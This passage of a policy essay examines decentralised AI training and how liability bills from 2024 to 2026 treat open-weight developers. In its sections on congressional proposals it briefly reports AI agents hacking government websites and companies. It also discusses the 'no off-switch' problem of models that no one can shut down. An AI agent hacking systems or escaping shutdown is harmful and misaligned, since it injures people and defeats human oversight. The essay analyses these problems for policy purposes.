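Bitcoin is a more encouraging precedent for organisers because it pays its participants, who have built about $30 billion of equipment. The same money could buy a data centre capable of a training run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. From these two cases, Epoch AI concludes that training runs over the internet could grow between 50-fold and 5,000-fold, and could keep growing rapidly for three to six years.

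Even if internet training runs could grow 5,000-fold, they would reach that limit in under three years at 20-fold a year. Frontier runs would grow almost 100-fold in that time, so internet runs would still be about 20 times behind, with no obvious source of further rapid growth.

Growth has been much slower since then. Covenant-72B used only about 1.6 times as much computation as Consilience. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (April 2026) reported plans for a far larger model on the network that Covenant AI had used, but no such model is known to have appeared.

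In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. That is about 1,000 times the computation used to train Covenant-72B, so the measured gap has not narrowed. The true gap is probably wider, because leading companies rarely publish these figures. If frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest by December 2026 would use about 10,000 times as much computation as Covenant-72B did.

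In October 2026 Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen of the Decentralization Research Center, an organisation sympathetic to decentralisation, published a study based on 36 interviews with people who build or research alternatives to concentrated AI. They found working alternatives at most stages, but not in chip manufacturing or the training of the largest models.

Large companies have little reason to train over the public internet because they can lay their own cables. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical company that links 23 data centres with 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre to get enough electricity. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

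### Motives and money

The founders mostly say they want to reduce dependence on a few large companies. Lidin and colleagues want to lower the cost of taking part in training large models. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, write that more AI models should be trainable "without depending on a hyperscaler", meaning one of the largest data-centre companies. Avraham and colleagues also want contributors to own a model collectively and profit from it.

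None of these papers gives liability as a reason for decentralising, though engineers would be unlikely to discuss it in a technical report. The origin of the methods is more informative. Google DeepMind, part of one of the world's richest companies, developed DiLoCo. Epoch AI explains that large companies study such methods partly to reuse older chips and cope with equipment failures. The volunteer run reported in 2021 also came before the lawsuits over image generators and chatbots.

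By mid-2025, six start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million in total, according to Kryś and colleagues. Nous Research had raised $50 million, Gensyn $43 million, Prime Intellect and Flower Labs $20 million each, Pluralis $7.6 million and Berkeley Compute $5 million. A single leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so these companies would need other people's chips regardless of liability law.

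Paying for those chips is hard too. Covenant-72B ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards contributors with its own tokens. Participation fell below what the organisers needed during training, so they had to extend the schedule. TAO Daily's *Covenant AI’s TGIF Recap* reports that contributors had little room to improve their performance, given token prices and the cost of B200 chips. A higher token price could attract more contributors, but a drop partway through a run could leave it short of computers.

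Prime Intellect has moved towards a more conventional business. It trained INTELLECT-3, the successor to its internet-trained models, centrally. By October 2026 it was selling training, computing power and access to models, and its coding assistant had processed more than eight trillion tokens, according to *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026). A company with a growing business has more to lose in court than a volunteer network would.

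### Who still runs the networks

Prime Intellect and Nous Research approved the participants in INTELLECT-1 and Consilience, so both runs had an obvious organiser. Pluralis let strangers join but still kept some control. It managed the Authorizer, a program that admitted each machine and assigned it a part of the model. Only Pluralis's own machines averaged the contributors' updates, and the company ran the model's first and last layers itself.

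Avraham and colleagues describe their system as one that no single entity owns or orchestrates, but acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". Pluralis could have stopped the run by switching those nodes off. The company kept control for practical reasons. If an unreliable contributor left while averaging other people's updates, part of that round's work would be lost.

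Covenant-72B came closer to having no gatekeeper, since anyone with suitable chips could help train it without permission. But in each round, a program called a validator tested the participants' updates and decided which to use. On average, about 24 participants submitted updates and the validator accepted updates from 17. Covenant AI also chose the training data and changed the settings during the run. Participants exchanged updates through storage accounts at Cloudflare, an American company, and a court could order it to close those accounts.

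The underlying network, Bittensor, may also have had a controller. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, and that its founder, Sam Dare, accused the network's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping authority over it. According to Unchained, Dare also alleged that Steeves had suspended the token payments that were the team's income. These are one side's claims in a business dispute. However, Crowdfund Insider's *Covenant AI Announces Exit from Bittensor Project After Calling it Decentralization “Theatre”* (2026) reports that three people managed the keys needed to update the network, much as bZeroX once held the keys to its trading platform.

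Somebody injured by one of these models could therefore identify someone to sue. Pluralis, Prime Intellect and Covenant AI each organised a run under its own name, and a plaintiff could accuse them of training or releasing a model carelessly. On a network that issues tokens, some token holders might also be liable as partners. Collecting damages would be harder, because the six start-ups had raised $145 million in total, less than a tenth of what Anthropic agreed to pay authors. The smallest of them might be unable to pay the damages for one serious injury.

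Pluralis is also working on what it calls an unextractable model, which could eventually be harder to control. No participant ever holds all the weights or can copy them from the others, so people can use the model only through the network. The purpose is commercial, since contributors cannot easily charge for a model that anyone can download. If one company coordinated the network, it could still withdraw the model from everyone at once, which it cannot do after publishing weights. If nobody coordinated the network and its participants were numerous and anonymous, the architecture would be unaccountable. Kryś and colleagues note that people in the field already recognise this "no off-switch" problem but have no clear solution.

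The Pluralis-8B run was still far from that point. Each contributor held only part of the model, but Pluralis regularly saved copies of the parts to cloud storage, so the company could presumably have assembled the whole.

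## How liability bills treat open-weight developers, 2024 to 2026

Legislators who want to make AI developers liable have to decide who pays when someone else modifies an open-weight model and causes harm with it. They face this question whether the developer trained the model in one data centre or over the internet. Some of the rules they have written since 2024 would encourage developers to publish weights, and others would discourage it.

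### California's SB 1047

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered AI models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million to train. Before releasing one, a developer would have had to take reasonable care to stop it from causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The state attorney general would have enforced the bill.

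The duty extended to derivative models. If a user spent a few hundred dollars removing a model's safeguards and somebody then used the result to attack a power grid, the attorney general could have asked whether the original developer had taken reasonable care to prevent this. The modifier became the responsible developer only after at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP of further training, at a cost of more than $10 million. People who strip safeguards rarely spend that much, so the original developer would nearly always have remained responsible. The bill required only reasonable care, so the developer would not have been liable for every misuse. But only a host can block a dangerous user, so the duty gave developers a reason to host their models.

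SB 1047's shutdown requirement had the opposite effect. Developers had to be able to shut down their models, and critics feared that this would include copies on other people's computers. Wiener amended it to cover only copies the developer controlled. The change was sensible, since no company can shut down a model on a stranger's computer, but it also meant that a developer had less to shut down once it had released its weights.

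The bill would also have required courts to ignore the legal separation between affiliated companies if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to limit liability, and if this would otherwise have frustrated recovery. This provision would have made a shell company much less useful for avoiding liability, but it would not have covered a developer that let an independent university publish its model.

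Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it covered only large, expensive models although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. No developer had to comply, so the bill offers no evidence of how companies would have behaved under it.

### The European directives

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help injured people prove negligence claims under national law. It would have let a court order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system, and sometimes presume that the company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. National law would still mostly have decided how much care was owed by developers, including those that published model weights. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

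The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. People can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to private property or data. A company could not use the directive to claim compensation if an AI agent hacked its computers.

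The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so it does not cover a student who publishes a small model as a hobby. It probably does cover a company that publishes weights to attract customers to its cloud service, because the directive recognises that a business can supply something commercially without charging for it. A model whose licence excludes some users would also be hard to fit within the exemption, because the directive's preamble describes free and open-source software as software that people can freely use, modify and redistribute.

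The exemption does not protect businesses that build on exempt software. If a German company puts the student's model into a medical assistant that injures a patient, the company is liable for the defect, on the principle that a business adapting a model should answer for it. However, a volunteer who strips a model's safeguards and gives away the result is also exempt. If the person who then misuses it has no money, the victim may recover nothing under the directive, though ordinary negligence law would still apply to the volunteer.

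Under the directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer. But the directive defines control to include consenting to other people's modifications, so an injured person could argue that an open licence gives that consent and the original developer remains responsible. No court has yet decided whether a general permission to modify is enough.

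Control also affects how long a manufacturer remains liable. A manufacturer is normally not liable for a defect that arose after it put the product on the market. It loses this defence if the product is still within its control and the defect comes from a software update or the lack of a necessary safety update. The provider of a hosted model plainly has such control, so it has to keep the model safe. A developer that has published a model's weights can argue that it has no control over the copies. If courts agree, the directive will give developers some reason to publish weights.

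The directive also makes offshoring less useful. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. A distributor can also become liable if it fails to identify a responsible supplier within a month of the victim's request. But a German who downloads a Chinese model for private use puts nothing on the market, so is not an importer. The rule works best when a European business sells a foreign product to other people.

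The EU's AI Act, which regulates developers but does not set damages, has a narrower open-source exemption. Developers of qualifying open models are exempt from some technical documentation requirements, unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Commission guidelines from 2025 generally treat someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. This threshold is close to the 30% ratio in SB 1047, and it likewise leaves the original developer as the only party to regulate for most derivative models.

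### The AI LEAD Act

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937) on 29 September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee. Hawley's office said in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* that the bill would classify AI systems as products. Durbin wanted the threat of lawsuits to make companies design for safety.

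The bill has no open-source exemption. A developer would be liable for careless design or inadequate warnings, and strictly liable if its product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when somebody used or misused it in a foreseeable way. Individuals, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General could all sue.

Strict liability would not cover harm "solely caused by a substantial modification", but this defence would help open-weight developers very little. A modification is substantial only if it alters the product's purpose, design or use, and the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. Open licences usually authorise modification, and developers know that people strip safeguards from published models, so they could hardly claim not to have anticipated this. Even if a modification counted as substantial, the developer would have to show that it was the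 only cause of the harm. If the developer's training gave the model the knowledge needed to attack a power grid, and the user only removed its refusals, that training would have contributed to the harm.

The word "anticipated" could also discourage careful testing. A developer that studies how users might remove its safeguards creates evidence that it foresaw the risk. Courts could avoid rewarding ignorance by asking what a reasonable developer would have anticipated.

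Anyone who substantially modifies a product or deliberately misuses it would be liable as if they were its developer. The bill calls anyone who uses or operates an AI system a deployer, including for personal use. An ordinary deployer would not be liable merely for owning or using the system, unless the developer is insolvent or outside the court's reach. In that case, the deployer can be liable "to the same extent" as the developer would have been.

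Suppose an Ohio company runs a customer service agent on a model from a Beijing developer, and a defect in the model causes a customer a loss. If an American court has no jurisdiction over the developer, the customer can claim the whole loss from the Ohio company, which can then try to recover the money from the developer. If the Ohio company had used a model from a solvent American developer, the court would have to dismiss the company from the case once the developer was a party, unless the company had modified or misused the model.

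Foreign developers would also have to name an agent in the United States who could receive lawsuits. A developer without one could not deploy its products there, and the Attorney General could ask a court to stop it. This would work against a company that sells access to a hosted model, but would do little about weights that Americans can already download.

The bill's definitions could also cover decentralised training. A "person" can be an unincorporated association, which is how a court classified Ooki DAO, and "design" includes training and the choice of data. An organiser such as Covenant AI would almost certainly count as a developer. It is less clear whether someone who only lends computers for a training run would.

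The bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after it becomes law, even over earlier conduct. This is harsher on developers who publish their models' weights than on those who host their models. OpenAI could change GPT-5 on the day the bill passed, but it could not correct copies of gpt-oss that people had already downloaded.

### State transparency laws

The state laws that followed SB 1047 deal mainly with transparency and audits. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). These laws do not specify who compensates the victim of a modified model. They could still affect lawsuits, because a plaintiff can compare a company's conduct with its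 published framework.

### The American proposals of 2026

Congress returned to liability in 2026. A draft called the Trump America AI Act, which appeared by March, would have required developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The Trump administration itself preferred existing law. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety was for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026).

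Existing law may not do what Bessent hopes. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, quotes Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, who says it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they ask a model to do. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable". LawAI had told senators that existing law would not do enough to deter criminal misuse and might penalise the wrong people.

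In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would create a duty of care for developers. According to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), companies would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of certain unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court. The bill would override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power to give the government.

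The Senate draft would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities. Among American companies, Reuters attributed these to Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, which keep their strongest models closed, so the bill might at first have little effect on open weights. How long that lasts depends on how legislators define "most advanced". If they set a fixed level of capability, open models could reach it within a year, given their recent lag. If they cover only the leading models at any given time, an open model could reach the same abilities a few months later and remain outside the law.

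On 30 September Hawley held a hearing on AI agents that had hacked government websites and outside companies. He argued that AI systems are products, and that people who make them recklessly should pay if an agent shuts down a hospital or a bank. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push to hold both makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable. Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

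The day before, Hawley had announced a bill that Senator Chris Murphy is also sponsoring (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). It would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Stanciuc describes the developer's duty as putting reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills. An open-weight developer could try to meet this duty by removing dangerous material from the training data, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro. Training a model to refuse requests would be a weaker defence because users can easily undo it. The bill might therefore change how developers prepare open models without stopping their release.

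Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, on 7 October. In an announcement carried by Targeted News Service, she presented the bill as a way to hold developers accountable for harm by their agents. Nicholas Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue. Stanciuc says developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

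For an open-weight agent, the result would depend on who counts as the developer. If it is always the original publisher, the publisher would have to pay for harm caused by copies it cannot see or correct, which would be a strong reason not to publish. If someone who modifies the agent becomes the developer instead, a small change by a user with no money could leave the victim with nobody who can pay damages.

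Three further bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each release. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy sponsor the third, the SAFE AI Act. They published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed around the start of December.

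Critics say the SAFE AI Act would end open release. A power to block dangerous models would not do that by itself, because a regulator could still approve an open model whose abilities are harmless even without safeguards. But the power would end open release of advanced models if the regulator required something no published model can offer, such as monitoring users or withdrawing every copy. A cautious regulator might also reject more open models than closed ones because it could not reverse a mistaken approval once a model was published.

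### Control, release and harm

The bills differ in what makes a developer liable. Some duties apply only while the developer can still change or stop the model. Others require care or permission before anyone else gets the model. A third group makes the developer pay if its product injures somebody, however careful the developer was. Several laws combine these types of duty.

| Law or proposal | Main trigger | Who pays or answers when somebody else modifies the model | Likely effect on open weights |
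|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, shutdown duty | Control | The developer, for copies it still controls | Encourages publication |
| SB 1047, duty of care | Release | The original developer if careless, unless the modifier spends over $10 million | Discourages publication |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Harm, with control extending liability for later defects | A commercial modifier, and perhaps the original developer if its licence allows changes | Mixed |
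| AI LEAD Act | Release and harm | Usually the original developer; the deployer if the developer is out of reach | Discourages publication, especially from abroad |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Release and use | The developer for reckless design, the user for reckless deployment | Favours built-in limits |
| CLAIM Act draft | Harm | Depends on who counts as the developer | Could discourage publication strongly |
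| SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER | Release | The developer answers to a regulator before release | Discourages publication of dangerous models |

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company would earn $100 million by hosting a model and $80 million by publishing its weights. Without liability, it would host. Under a control rule, it expects to pay $40 million in damages if it hosts and $5 million if it publishes. It would then keep $60 million by hosting and $75 million by publishing, so the law pushes it towards open weights.

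Under a release rule, the same company expects to pay $10 million if it hosts its model and $40 million if it publishes it, because it has to anticipate misuse that it can't stop after publication. It therefore keeps hosting. The rule can also change a company's decision. A cloud company that would earn $100 million by publishing and $80 million by hosting would be left with $60 million and $70 million after these payments, so it would close its model.

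A harm rule is neutral between hosting and publishing if both cause the same amount of harm. If either would lead to $30 million in damages, the first company still prefers hosting and the cloud company still prefers publishing. If publishing causes more harm, the developer pays more for it, which is what a legislator should want. The weakness of a harm rule is that it gives the developer a reason to become judgment-proof.

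### Whether open source should get special treatment

Choi would hold open-source developers to an ordinary negligence standard, so a developer that tests its model properly could still publish it without being liable for every misuse. The main objection is that even a careful developer may have to spend heavily to prove in court that it was careful, which is a bigger burden for a volunteer than for Meta.

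Choi's comparison with charities, which once could not be sued, suggests a compromise. The Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 protects individual volunteers from most claims of ordinary negligence but leaves the charity itself open to lawsuits. A similar law for AI could protect someone who contributes a correction to an open project but not the company that trains and publishes the model.

The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets and limited government, proposes tiered liability shields for open-source AI, with a developer's protection depending on the level of risk. This would spare low-risk projects many of the legal costs. But it is difficult to assign a general-purpose model to a tier, since the same weights can be used to draft a letter or look for flaws in a bank's software. A tier based on training cost would also favour small models that have learned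 dangerous skills from larger ones. And if a shield protects only open models, it can reward a company for publishing a model that it would otherwise have hosted.

In *Supporting Openness & Safety*, Slater (2026) argues that duties should reflect what each party knows and controls, though he does not ask for an open-source exemption. He points out that many bills assume one company develops a product, distributes it and governs its use. He also cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that safety depends on how people deploy a model as well as on the model itself.

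Slater's main example is California's Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025, which requires operating systems to collect users' ages and pass an age range to applications. Apple and Microsoft can do that, but a volunteer project that maintains a version of Linux may have no user accounts. The law also seemed to cover people who had only contributed code. Open-source developers objected, and California legislators revised the law in 2026. It now covers stand-alone consumer products but not their components, and excludes anyone who distributes an operating system or application under a licence that lets people "copy, redistribute, and modify" it. Colorado took a similar approach.

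The exclusion was a success for open-source developers, but it concerned age checks and did not settle who pays for harm by an AI model. It also depends on the licence rather than on who controls the software, so a wealthy company that distributes its software under a suitable licence might qualify even if it still manages users' accounts. For age checks this probably does little harm, because few companies would give away their software to avoid asking for a birth date. The same wording in an AI liability law could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a developer, and would attract companies with no previous interest in openness.

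The control principle has a similar problem if legislators measure control at the time of the harm, because a developer could then escape liability by giving up control, as Grokster did in the 2004 appeals court ruling. The essay on dri.es avoids this by assigning responsibility for each decision to whoever made it. The developer of an open model controlled the data, the tests and the decision to publish, so it can answer for those even though it no longer controls how others use the model.

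### Rules that do not reward dispersal

An intent test removes most of the advantage of giving up control, as the Cox ruling did for contributory liability in copyright. But it also lets careless companies escape liability. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the September hearing that intent requirements suit human offenders and could limit the use of hacking laws against AI companies. He encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

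Hawley's plan uses a middle standard, recklessness, which generally means ignoring a known serious risk. A developer that found dangerous abilities in a model and published it anyway could be reckless, but one that never looked for them might not be, which would reward developers for not testing. Legislators could prevent this by treating a deliberate failure to test as knowledge, as Posner treated Aimster's encryption.

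A different kind of intent test, used in SB 1047's rule on affiliated companies, depends on whether a company chose its structure to avoid liability. This test suits a shell company with no business purpose, but it would rarely apply to open releases, because a developer can nearly always point to a commercial reason for publishing. Posner's question, whether giving up control brought a benefit that justified the harm, is more useful here because it does not require proof of motive. Judges would still have to weigh the benefits of open models, which they are not well placed to measure.

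Conditional safe harbours protect developers that take specified precautions. Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed one in 2025 for AI that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use. According to NBC News, it would protect developers from lawsuits if they published technical information about their models, unless they acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct. Professionals would remain responsible for the advice they give. Open-weight and closed developers can publish this information equally easily, so the condition itself favours neither.

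Other safe harbour conditions would favour one kind of developer. If developers had to monitor users to qualify, only those that host their models could do so. If they had to publish their weights, the safe harbour would reward companies for giving up control. Both kinds of developer can meet a requirement to test a model with its safeguards removed and withhold it if the results are bad. A safe harbour also needs a real threat of liability outside it, and internet providers largely stopped facing that threat in copyright law after the Cox decision.

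Bills can address developers who cannot be held to account by placing duties on hosts and other deployers. SB 1047 would have required companies that rent out very large amounts of computing power to identify customers who could use it to train a covered model, and to be able to shut that computing power off. The AI LEAD Act would instead make the deployer pay when the developer cannot.

This second approach could lose customers for developers who can't be sued. Suppose a bank expects its chatbot to cause $3 million in damages, and a model from an unreachable developer would cost $2 million less than one from a solvent American company. Today the bank might choose the cheaper model and expect the developer to bear any liability for defects. Under the AI LEAD Act, the bank would have to count the $3 million as its own cost, making the American model $1 million cheaper overall.

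The same rule would hurt honest developers with little money. Pluralis's assets might not cover a serious claim, so a bank would have as much reason to avoid its models as those from an anonymous group abroad. Start-ups could address this with compulsory or voluntary insurance, if they could get it, but the largest companies would have an advantage either way.

Deployer liability also works only if the deployer has assets to lose. It would cover a business that runs Kimi K3.1 Pro in a data centre, and the cloud company too if a court treats it as an operator of the model. Someone who uses a small model on a laptop to commit fraud is already liable for the fraud but usually cannot pay. For small models, the last party with both money and a choice to make is the developer, who decides whether to publish the model. If a rule exempts that decision from liability, the victim can recover very little.
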